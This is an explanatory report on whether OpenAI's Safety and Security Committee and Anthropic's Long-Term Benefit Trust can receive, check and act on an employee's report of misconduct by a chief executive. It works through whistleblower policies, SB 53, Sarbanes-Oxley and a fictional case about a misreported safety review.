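# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as Recipients of Reports About Leadership

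## The two bodies and the problem of a report about the chief executive

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each company has a body separate from its ordinary management that monitors how it handles the risks. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee (the Committee), a group of its directors. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect and remove some of its directors. People inside and outside the industry often describe the two bodies as checks on the companies' chief executives, Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. One way to examine that claim is to ask what would happen if an employee reported evidence that the chief executive had done something wrong.

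### Why the chief executive is a special case

Most complaints at work go to someone more senior. An engineer who thinks a colleague botched a safety test tells her manager. If the manager does nothing, she can go to the manager's own manager, or to the legal, human resources or compliance department. At each step, someone senior to the person she is complaining about has the authority to investigate and fix the problem. This doesn't work for a complaint about the chief executive, because every line of management ends there. In most companies the general counsel and the head of human resources also answer to the chief executive, who can usually replace them. An accusation that follows the ordinary route therefore reaches the accused, or someone whose job depends on the accused.

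The chief executive then learns early who has complained, perhaps before anyone has secured the evidence. The staff who would normally investigate work for the chief executive, and directors get much of what they know about the company from the chief executive's office. A report that a model behaves dangerously is easier to handle. The chief executive may be slow to act on it, but is not its subject and often has good reason to want to hear it.

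At a frontier AI company, the accusations at issue are mostly about decisions that outsiders cannot see:

- The chief executive misled the board about a safety review, by telling directors that a model had passed when it had failed or by leaving out the result that mattered.
- The chief executive overrode a release decision. The people responsible had decided to hold a model back, and it went out anyway.
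- The chief executive used a model in secret, running an unreleased system for purposes that the directors knew nothing about.
- The chief executive retaliated against an employee who had raised one of these matters, through dismissal, lost pay or lost access to the work.

Some of these are much harder to prove than others. Retaliation leaves a dated personnel decision, though the company will nearly always have another reason on file. Secret use may leave only access logs that a handful of people can read. Misleading the board is unusual because the directors are witnesses. They know what the chief executive told them, but not what the chief executive knew at the time. The employee may have the test results but no record of what the board was told. Somebody has to combine the two accounts to prove much, which is a large part of why it matters where the report goes.

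### Who hires and dismisses a chief executive

Directors and officers run a corporation. Directors sit on the board, which meets from time to time and makes or approves the largest decisions. Officers, such as the chief executive, the president and the general counsel, manage the business day to day. One person can be both. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust described the usual division of power, in which shareholders elect the directors and may remove them, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, and the chief executive and other leaders hire and manage everyone else. Normally, then, the directors can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, and shareholders who want one dismissed have to persuade the board or replace directors.

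Boards do much of their work through small committees of their own members. US law, for example, requires listed companies to have an audit committee, whose independent directors oversee the accounts and receive complaints about accounting. A committee can study a subject far more closely than the full board can, but it generally has only the powers that the board or the law has given it. Its members may reach a firm conclusion about an officer and still need the full board to vote on it.

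OpenAI and Anthropic have both departed from the standard arrangement, in different ways. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that runs the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and holds a large equity stake in it. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect or remove its directors, who must serve its charitable purpose and answer to the state officials who supervise charities. The Foundation and the Group have separate boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, but an employee who wants to write to "the board" of OpenAI has to decide which one she means.

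OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary company put shareholders' financial interests first, while directors of a PBC must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (November 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, they could not have refused an offer so far above their advisers' valuation without breaching their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC would also have had to weigh the company's public purpose and the people the sale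 affected.

PBC status helps an employee with an accusation less than it may seem to. It widens what directors may consider once they have her report, but it doesn't give her anyone new to send it to. It also doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone besides the shareholders, as Anthropic conceded when it explained why it wanted the Trust as well.

Anthropic departs from the standard arrangement in who holds the votes. A company can issue several classes of shares, each with its own rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public offering, a Class A share carries one vote, while a Class N share, which mostly goes to business partners, has the same economic rights but generally no vote. The Trust holds the Class T share, which has no economic rights but lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

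The Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees hold property to serve an aim, whereas the trustees of an ordinary trust hold it to benefit particular people, such as the children of the person who set it up. The property here is the Class T share, and the aim is the same as Anthropic's public purpose.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Committee is part of the Foundation board and covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company that runs the business. OpenAI created it in 2024, with Altman among its first members, to make recommendations to the full board. After a 90-day review, it became an oversight committee under an outside chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists three other members at that time: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive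 of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government body that tests frontier models. He is also a non-voting observer on the Group board. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it named only him and Kolter as members, so it is unclear how many of the other three still serve.

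### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's trustees are in effect a shareholder with one very unusual share, not a committee of Anthropic's board. They influence the company mainly by choosing who sits on its board. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The Trust had four members when Kahn (2026) reported on it on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it and is the only original trustee still serving. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar,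 a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Christiano, now on OpenAI's Committee, was one of the first five trustees and is the only person known to have served on both bodies.

The directors the Trust elects are a separate group from its trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats on Anthropic's board in early October, shortly before the company went public, and assigns four of them to the Trust. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, held three, and the fourth was vacant. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of the filing. On paper, that committee resembles OpenAI's Safety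 and Security Committee more closely than the Trust does.

The mismatch affects what a report can achieve at each company. An engineer who writes to OpenAI's Committee reaches members of the board that controls the business. If she writes to Anthropic's Trust, she reaches people who don't sit on the company's board but can change its membership.

### What the companies set the bodies up to do

Neither company presented its body as a place for complaints. OpenAI's 2024 update made the Committee responsible for overseeing the processes that guide how the company develops and releases models. Company leaders would brief members on safety evaluations before major releases, and members could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. They would also receive regular technical reports. None of these duties concerns accusations against officers. The closest thing to a channel for staff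 is a promise of "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. An engineer might be able to raise a concern there if she is one of the representatives and none of her superiors is present.

Anthropic described the Trust in similarly broad terms. It expected the trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy and to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than race to be first to market. The trustees would also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic's description does not mention reports from employees either.

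Later descriptions leave more room for employee reports. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and an employee who read that could reasonably conclude that the Trust was the right place to send a report. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes the Committee's role as overseeing risk management at OpenAI. Some employees have already treated the Committee as a recipient. In October 2026, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to it, among other bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) explains that they did so because the Committee's members "hold oversight responsibility for safety".

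Although the founding announcements don't mention such reports, trustees or committee members could still decide to take up an accusation that no rule had assigned to them. But the employee would be relying on that decision, and she would have to report before she knew what they would decide.

### An invented case and four questions

A single fictional case makes it possible to put the same questions to both companies. It describes neither Altman nor Amodei.

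An engineer works on the team that reviews new models at a company whose rules require each model to pass this review before public release. The latest model fails because, in testing, it gives working help with an attack that the company has said its products must refuse to assist. She sends a write-up of the result to the chief executive, who acknowledges it. Some days later she sees a slide from a board meeting at which the chief executive told the directors that the model had passed. The company then releases the model. She has her write-up, the acknowledgement and a copy of the slide, but not the minutes of the meeting.

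Her evidence is strong, but there could be an innocent explanation. Another team may have fixed the model and tested it again without telling her. A deputy may have prepared the slide from an out-of-date summary, and the chief executive may have repeated it in good faith. To tell these possibilities apart from a lie, whoever takes up her report needs the later test records, the minutes, and the chief executive's messages from the days in between.

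Her chances at either company depend on four questions:

1. Does the report arrive? There may or may not be a written rule that tells her where to send an accusation against the chief executive, and a route that reaches the body without passing through the chief executive's own staff.
2. Can the body check it? Its members need an information right, meaning an entitlement to documents, briefings or notice that does not depend on the goodwill of the accused.
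3. Is the body free of the accused? This turns on who appoints its members, who pays them, whether the chief executive sits among them, and what other ties they have to the company.
4. Can it act? The strongest response is a removal power, the legal ability to dismiss an officer or a director, whether directly or by replacing the people who can. Delaying a release is a weaker one.

A body can do well on some of these and still be useless to her. Trustees with the power to replace half a board can't act on a slide they never hear about. Committee members who receive her report but can't obtain the test records will have to choose between her word and the chief executive's. Even the power to remove a chief executive may not settle the matter. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

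The evidence on all four questions has to come from public documents, such as regulatory filings, published policies and the companies' own statements. Where a power rests on an unpublished document, nobody outside the company can confirm it or rule it out, so it is best described as "unverified". loops noted on 7 October 2026 that Anthropic had not published the agreement governing the Trust, nor a separate voting agreement that may bind the Trust in its choice of directors. The same caution applies to any internal policy or committee paper that OpenAI describes but has not released.

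## Where written rules send a complaint about a chief executive

US lawmakers have dealt before with accusations against top officers over accounting. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that accounting scandals could bring the company down. Lay passed her concerns to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had advised Enron on some of the deals in question. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron went bankrupt that December. In June 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, found that the company had hidden billions of dollars of expenses. After the finance chief asked her to postpone her audit, she went to the chair of the board's audit committee. Within two weeks the board had dismissed the finance chief.

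Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, making Cooper's route a legal requirement for companies listed on a stock exchange.

### The audit committee as a legal model

Section 301 of the Act sets out what an audit committee must be able to do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, put the section into effect in 2003 with Rule 10A-3, under which exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply. Four of the requirements bear on a report about a chief executive:

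- The committee must set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously.
- Its members must be independent. Apart from their pay as directors, they may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and they may not be affiliated with it.
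- It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers whenever it decides that it needs them.
- The company must pay those advisers, and the committee decides how much money is appropriate.

Suppose a bookkeeper learns that the chief executive has told staff to record next year's sales as this year's. She can send her evidence to the audit committee without giving her name. The committee can hire a law firm that has never worked for the company, and the chief executive can't stop it by refusing to pay. The committee must have a procedure for complaints like hers, so she doesn't have to rely on a director taking an interest.

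Even in accounting, Section 301 doesn't require the audit committee to investigate every complaint or to tell the complainant what it found. At many companies a hotline contractor or the compliance department opens complaints first, so the committee may see only what they pass on. Like most board committees, it usually needs a vote of the full board to dismiss the chief executive.

The bigger limit for an AI company is the subject matter. A failed safety test isn't an accounting matter, and neither is a false slide about the test. But if a company told investors in a securities filing that all its models pass a safety review, a false statement about the review could also mislead shareholders, and an audit committee would have good reason to care. Many companies also choose to send all kinds of complaints through the audit committee's hotline. Still, section 301 doesn't guarantee that a safety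 complaint from an engineer at a frontier company will reach anyone on the board.

The rule also applies to the two companies differently. OpenAI's shares were not listed when it wrote its current complaints policy, so SEC rules did not require the Audit Committee that the policy mentions. Anthropic takes on the section 301 duties with its Nasdaq listing. Anthropic's registration statement describes it as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some governance rules, and according to Reuters' account of the filing, Anthropic is using the exemption for the committee that nominates directors. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, so federal law will guarantee an Anthropic employee with evidence of false accounts a way to report it without going through the chief executive.

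### California's rule for safety complaints

The nearest thing to section 301 for AI safety is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also added whistleblower rules to the state's labor code.

Under those rules a large developer must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute materially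 to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

After an employee files a report, the company must update them every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

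That exception is the only part of SB 53 that deals with an accused leader. It frees the company from having to show the report to the accused, but it doesn't forbid anyone from doing so. It also doesn't name anyone to take over the investigation. The other officers still receive the report, and most of them answer to the chief executive.

The quarterly duty does help the employee, because every director other than the accused should see her report within about three months, whatever the compliance staff think of it. If she alleges that the chief executive misled the board, those directors are also witnesses to what the board was told.

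The quarterly report doesn't necessarily reach the Committee or the Trust, because it is owed to the directors of the company that develops the models. At OpenAI that would most naturally mean the Group board. The Committee belongs to the Foundation board, so its members would be entitled to the report only if they were also Group directors. At Anthropic, the directors whom the Trust elects would receive the report, but the trustees would not.

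### OpenAI's two procedures

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies for, among other things, an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards. OpenAI's response, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), cited an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the Committee, which was then about a week old. Citing them together could suggest that hotline reports went to the Committee. Even if they did, the hotline would have been little use for a complaint about Altman, who was a Committee member at the time.

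In April 2024, OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock hotline for employees who would rather not use other channels, and it is still running. OpenAI (2024) published a short policy on raising concerns that October. The current rules are in the 13-page Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January. They apply to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI or its subsidiaries, and cover misconduct by any of them. A complaint about the chief executive is therefore within scope, but the policy has no separate procedure for one.

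OpenAI sorts reports into two categories and handles them differently. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on AI. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

An employee can report misconduct to her manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Staff check that the team receiving it has no conflict of interest. If the allegation is credible, investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. After deciding whether anyone broke a rule, they discuss their findings with colleagues who need to know, such as human resources. Then they report to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any discipline. The employee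 should hear back within 30 days.

This works for almost everyone at OpenAI, but a chief executive has no manager. The policy has no clause that passes the case to the board, the obvious substitute. The check for conflicts of interest might lead Compliance to decide that nobody inside the company should investigate its chief executive, but OpenAI doesn't explain who would investigate instead. Investigators "may" notify the Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, which leaves the decision with people who, in most companies, ultimately work for the chief executive.

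The Committee has a role only in the procedure for AI Safety Concerns. Compliance, which also runs the Integrity Line, reviews the concern with experts in the subject. If they find that the right people have already made the decision, or are making it, they may take no further action. Otherwise they may escalate the concern "as appropriate" to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that reviews model risks) or to the Committee. The employee doesn't choose which of these receives it, and senior leadership includes the chief executive. The review's purpose is to find out whether the right decision-makers had enough information, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation.

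That purpose would suit a complaint that the chief executive misled the board. If directors count as decision-makers on a release, a chief executive who gave them a false test result left them without sufficient information. But the procedure is meant for honest disagreements about risk, and the reviewers would have to decide for themselves that this was not one.

OpenAI's policy lists recipients for misconduct reports only as examples, so it does not stop an employee from writing to the Committee directly. OpenAI has described the Committee's work in announcements, but no known public charter sets out how its members must handle complaints. Whether an unpublished charter imposes any duty is unverified.

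### What reviewers found in OpenAI's policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies on raising concerns, had assessed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary review, called the new version the most comprehensive from any frontier company. OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI particularly welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because it had worried that putting the company's lawyers in charge created a conflict of interest.

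Its remaining criticisms matter most for reports about leaders. AIWI found no information on how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct way to escalate to the Committee. AIWI also found that the policy contains no commitment to four things it understood SB 53 to require:

- monthly updates throughout an investigation, where OpenAI promises one update within 30 days and a message when the case closes;
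- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- a yearly notice to employees of their rights;
- a separate escalation process when the accused is a senior leader.

The final item goes beyond the statute, which only exempts the accused from the quarterly sharing, but the policy still has a gap. SB 53 binds OpenAI whether or not the policy repeats its terms, and AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of this in practice. But an employee deciding whether to report her chief executive can't see whether it does. AIWI thought that well-informed insiders might avoid the channel for this reason, especially when reporting senior leaders.

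AIWI also gave OpenAI credit for going beyond SB 53 by letting employees such as salespeople and accountants use the anonymous channel, not just the safety staff whom the law covers.

Outsiders cannot tell how these rules work in practice. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, asked companies to publish how often staff use their internal channels and what happens to the reports. He called this "Level 2 transparency", a step beyond publishing the policy itself. OpenAI had not committed to it. Such figures could show whether Compliance has ever sent a staff concern to the Committee, and the words "as appropriate" would mean less than they seem to if it never had.

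Reporters treated OpenAI's new whistleblower policy as a competitive move. Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that it followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other AI companies. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is clearly ahead when the report is about a chief executive.

### Anthropic's scaling policy and its unpublished rules

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records companies' answers to a safety nonprofit's survey in November 2025. OpenAI linked to its policy, while Anthropic answered that it had a policy but had not made it public, and that it expected to share more soon. By late January 2026, Anthropic had published one part, the RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy.

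According to AIWI's first review, the new procedure covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's commitments on testing its models for catastrophic risks and on the safeguards they need. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which it had not published. The procedure is for employees and directors, and AIWI thought outside research and evaluation partners could probably use it too.

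Employees can file a report without giving their name through NAVEX, a third-party reporting service. They can use a personal device, even after leaving the company, and they get a password for exchanging messages about the case later. By default the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. Anthropic gave that job to co-founder Jared Kaplan in 2024.

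A complaint about the chief executive therefore goes first to a colleague of the chief executive. The RSP in force when Anthropic published the procedure worsened the problem by making the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly responsible for the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. An employee who thought a release had broken the RSP could be complaining to one of the two people who had approved it.

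Anthropic had partly foreseen this. In the same version of the RSP, it promised a way to escalate a report to one or more directors if the report concerned the officer's own conduct, and it committed the officer to updating the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance. But a report that accused only the chief executive would not qualify for that escalation. It would stay with the officer, who would decide how soon the directors heard about it. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, so these clauses are better evidence of how it designed the procedure than of how the procedure works today.

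Anthropic's other channels for safety concerns are less useful for a complaint about its chief executive. *Voluntary Commitments*, a page in the company's Transparency Hub, lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and the anonymous RSP channel. The forum would be a poor place for an engineer to accuse Dario Amodei of misleading the board. None of the three descriptions mentions the Trust.

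The unpublished policies cover accusations that don't involve the RSP, such as a claim that the chief executive secretly used an unreleased model or punished an employee for a complaint unrelated to the RSP. It is unverified who receives those reports and who takes over if the accused is the chief executive.

The Nasdaq listing should make some of this public. A listed company must publish a code of conduct that applies to its chief executive and identifies a person to whom employees should report violations. Anyone will then be able to see whether that person works for the chief executive.

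The listing should also make the board's committees clearer to employees. The audit committee must accept complaints about accounting, as at any listed company. The safety and risk committee seems better suited to the engineer's report, but no law requires a company to have such a committee, and this one has only the duties that Anthropic's board has given it. Whether those duties include hearing complaints against officers is unverified. Anthropic amended its registration statement on 2 November, but the changes mostly filled in financial figures, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

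The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave every company it graded a zero for the right to appeal to an independent body or a board committee. An employee whose complaint about a chief executive ends with the compliance department has the most to gain from an appeal to directors. The grades came out before either company's current policy, so they don't show whether those policies allow one, but AIWI still found no such appeal at OpenAI two months later.

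### The White House accord's board committee

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. That committee could in principle do for safety what the audit committee does for accounting.

The accord's reported terms don't make the committee a recipient of complaints about a chief executive. They include no procedure for employee complaints, no right to hire advisers and no rule about an accused chief executive. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, so an employee could not go to court to make the committee read her report. By contrast, an exchange can delist a company whose audit committee doesn't meet the SEC's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a board safety committee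 before they signed, so each might argue that it already complied.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argued that under a voluntary scheme a company shares only what it wants to and hides the rest. Its main evidence was that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the signing for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Koch, Turner and Scorah are campaigners as well as critics. Their point about voluntary schemes holds whoever was right about the dismissals, because a company's leaders would have a strong reason to hide an accusation against the chief executive.

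### Where the engineer's report would land

At OpenAI, the fictional engineer would first have to classify her complaint as an AI Safety Concern or as Misconduct, and her evidence fits both. OpenAI's examples of an AI Safety Concern include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the rules under which it tests and releases risky models. A release after a failed review would fit that example. But if the chief executive knew about the failure and released the model anyway, that would be an intentional violation of AI policy, which OpenAI classes as Misconduct.

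If she files it as Misconduct, an investigator can collect the test records, but the procedure gives the Committee no role. If she files it as an AI Safety Concern, the Committee may hear about it, but nobody opens a formal investigation. She could submit it under both categories and explain why. Either way, the report goes first to Compliance or another department inside the company.

Routine enquiries are good at clearing up honest mistakes. If another team had fixed the model and tested it again, Compliance could probably find the new results in a few days. It could probably also find out that a deputy had used an out-of-date summary. If the chief executive lied, however, asking the review team for its records could warn him before anyone had secured his messages.

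The Integrity Line would protect her less than she might expect. OpenAI says it can't use the line's technical data to identify a caller, but she sent her write-up to the chief executive and he acknowledged it. If anyone showed him the complaint, he would probably know it was hers.

Taking the slide would also be risky, because OpenAI's policy lists moving its documents outside its IT system as a form of theft unless the law protects doing so. She would be safer leaving the slide where it is and telling the investigator where to find it, though that means relying on the company to preserve it.

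At Anthropic, her report would fall under the public procedure if the RSP required the review that the model failed. It would then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have taken part in the release decision. If the officer did take part and her evidence supports it, she should accuse the officer too, because under the 2025 version of the RSP a report went on to a director only if it accused the officer, though this is an odd reason to widen a complaint. If she suspects only the chief executive, she would have to trust the officer to tell the board.

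The RSP procedure covers the release, but misleading directors with the slide could fall under policies that Anthropic has not published. She might have to send the same facts through two channels without knowing who reads them in the second.

SB 53 gives an employee who reviews new models for dangerous behavior a fallback at both companies, since she probably counts as a covered employee. If the review is part of the company's published framework for catastrophic risks, releasing a model that failed it would break the law, which is one of the grounds for a report. The directors other than the chief executive should then see her report within a quarter, although the model would already be in public use.

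She could also skip the procedures and write directly to the Committee or the Trust. Neither company has published a rule on how members of these bodies should respond, and her legal protection might differ between the two. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem. A member of the Committee might count as someone with authority over her, because the Foundation controls the company that employs her. A trustee at Anthropic is neither her superior nor her colleague. If she writes only to the Trust and then loses her job, Anthropic could argue that SB 53 did not cover her letter.

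That uncertainty is one reason to follow AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything this serious. A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, and AIWI cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. The figure shows that using the proper channel doesn't prevent retaliation. It doesn't show that going outside is safer, since many of these people probably reported internally because that is where most people start. Both OpenAI's policy and SB 53 leave her free to go to the California attorney general, who doesn't work for the chief executive, without telling the company first.

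## What each body can find out without the chief executive's help

A member of OpenAI's Committee or an Anthropic trustee who reads the engineer's report has only the engineer's side of the story. The records that could confirm it or explain it away are on the systems of the company that the chief executive runs.

### Briefings, notice, documents and witnesses

A board or a trust can learn about a company in four ways, which people often run together under the word "informed":

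- Its members can receive briefings. Managers tell them what has happened, in a meeting or a written summary, and choose what to include.
- They can receive advance notice, meaning that the company has to warn them before it does certain things, such as sell itself.
- They can demand documents. The members decide which records they want, and the company has to hand them over.
- They can question staff without a manager in the room, or hire lawyers and technical experts to investigate for them.

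The false slide in the invented case was part of a briefing. If the directors doubted it and asked the chief executive for another briefing, he could repeat the claim or have a deputy repeat it. Advance notice wouldn't help much more. Members would learn that something is about to happen, but not whether the reasons for it are true, and the company has to give notice only for events on an agreed list.

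The test records are better evidence because the reviewers wrote them before anyone had a lie to cover up. A member who can demand them doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's honesty, but she does need to know what to ask for. She can find that out by questioning staff. If another team fixed the model and retested it, someone on that team can tell her and name the file. Outside investigators can also copy the chief executive's messages before he has much chance to delete them.

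Briefings still matter for proving afterwards that the chief executive lied. The slide records what the chief executive claimed, and the test records show what was true. If directors had heard nothing about the test, they could object to a bad release but could not show that they had been lied to.

Delaware law governs both companies and lets a director inspect the corporation's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Directors often just ask, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI when she wanted the documents behind an assurance from Altman. Shareholders have a weaker right. They need a proper purpose, and since 2025 they have mostly been limited to formal records, such as board minutes and the papers directors received before a decision.

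Neither right fits the two bodies neatly. The Committee's members are directors of the Foundation, while the safety review file would belong to the Group. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, but the Trust is a shareholder.

### What OpenAI's Committee sees

In September 2024, OpenAI said the Committee would be "briefed by company leadership", which includes the chief executive. The Committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and on what OpenAI's monitoring finds after a release. Those reports could be much more useful than a briefing if the testers write them and send them directly to the Committee. If they go through the chief executive's office first, the Committee still depends on the chief executive for its information. OpenAI didn't explain who prepares the reports.

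Members have sometimes seen more than summaries. Before OpenAI launched its o1 model in 2024, they reviewed the results of its safety evaluations and the criteria for judging it fit to launch. They have also asked for more than managers first offered. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the Committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and had many other times held a model up by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback.

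This is the best public evidence that the Committee can get the data it wants. But it comes from pre-release reviews, when managers wanted the Committee's approval and sending the data was the quickest way to get it. A chief executive accused of lying has no such reason to hurry. If the model has already been released, as in the invented case, the Committee would have to rely on OpenAI needing its approval for something else.

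In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they wouldn't oppose its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the full wording, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes very similar terms. Two of the commitments affect what the Committee can find out.

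The first concerns the chair, who may attend every meeting of the Group board and of its committees as an observer. He receives all the information that the Group's directors regularly receive, and any further information that goes to them about the safety and security of AI. This gives Kolter three things that OpenAI's complaints policy doesn't:

- He would see the slide. If the chief executive told the Group board that the model had passed, Kolter would have been entitled to attend the meeting and to receive the papers. He would be a witness to the claim.
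- He should receive the quarterly whistleblower reports under SB 53. The statute itself doesn't entitle him to them, but a report that reaches the Group's directors every quarter is information that they regularly receive.
- He could hear about a misconduct case. If Compliance told the Audit Committee about an accusation and that committee met to discuss it, Kolter would have the right to be there.

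These arrangements give Kolter the same information as the directors and no more, so a chief executive who misleads the Group board also misleads him as its observer. The California agreement also bars the chair from being a Group director. This keeps him at a distance from the business, but it also means he lacks a director's legal right to inspect the Group's records. He can ask for the review file, but as an observer he is entitled only to what the board has already received.

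Christiano has had an observer's seat on the Group board since September 2026, but the California agreement promises information only to the chair, so it is unverified whether he gets the same papers as the chair. He also can't bring the Committee what the US government learns from its own tests because, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he recuses himself in his government job from all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI.

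The other useful commitment requires the Group to provide, free of charge, the employees, advanced research, models and technical tools that the Foundation reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI was to put this into a contract between them, the Support and Services Agreement, which the Group can't end without the Foundation's written consent.

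The wording of this right is about support. Its examples are mostly things a charity would need to run programs, such as access to models, and they don't include internal messages or a personnel file. On a generous reading, it is also a right to demand documents and question staff, so the Foundation could ask for the review file as research and for an hour with the engineer's colleagues as access to employees. The right belongs to the Foundation, not the Committee, so if the Group refused, Kolter and Christiano would need the Foundation board to overrule it, and Altman sits on that board. Not For Private Gain notes that the Support and Services Agreement is not public, so whether the agreement covers an investigation of an officer is unverified.

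Whether the Committee can hire its own investigators is also unverified. OpenAI agreed that the Committee would keep the authority that the Foundation board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, which critics have asked the company to publish. The resolution might allow the Committee to hire a law firm, as an audit committee can.

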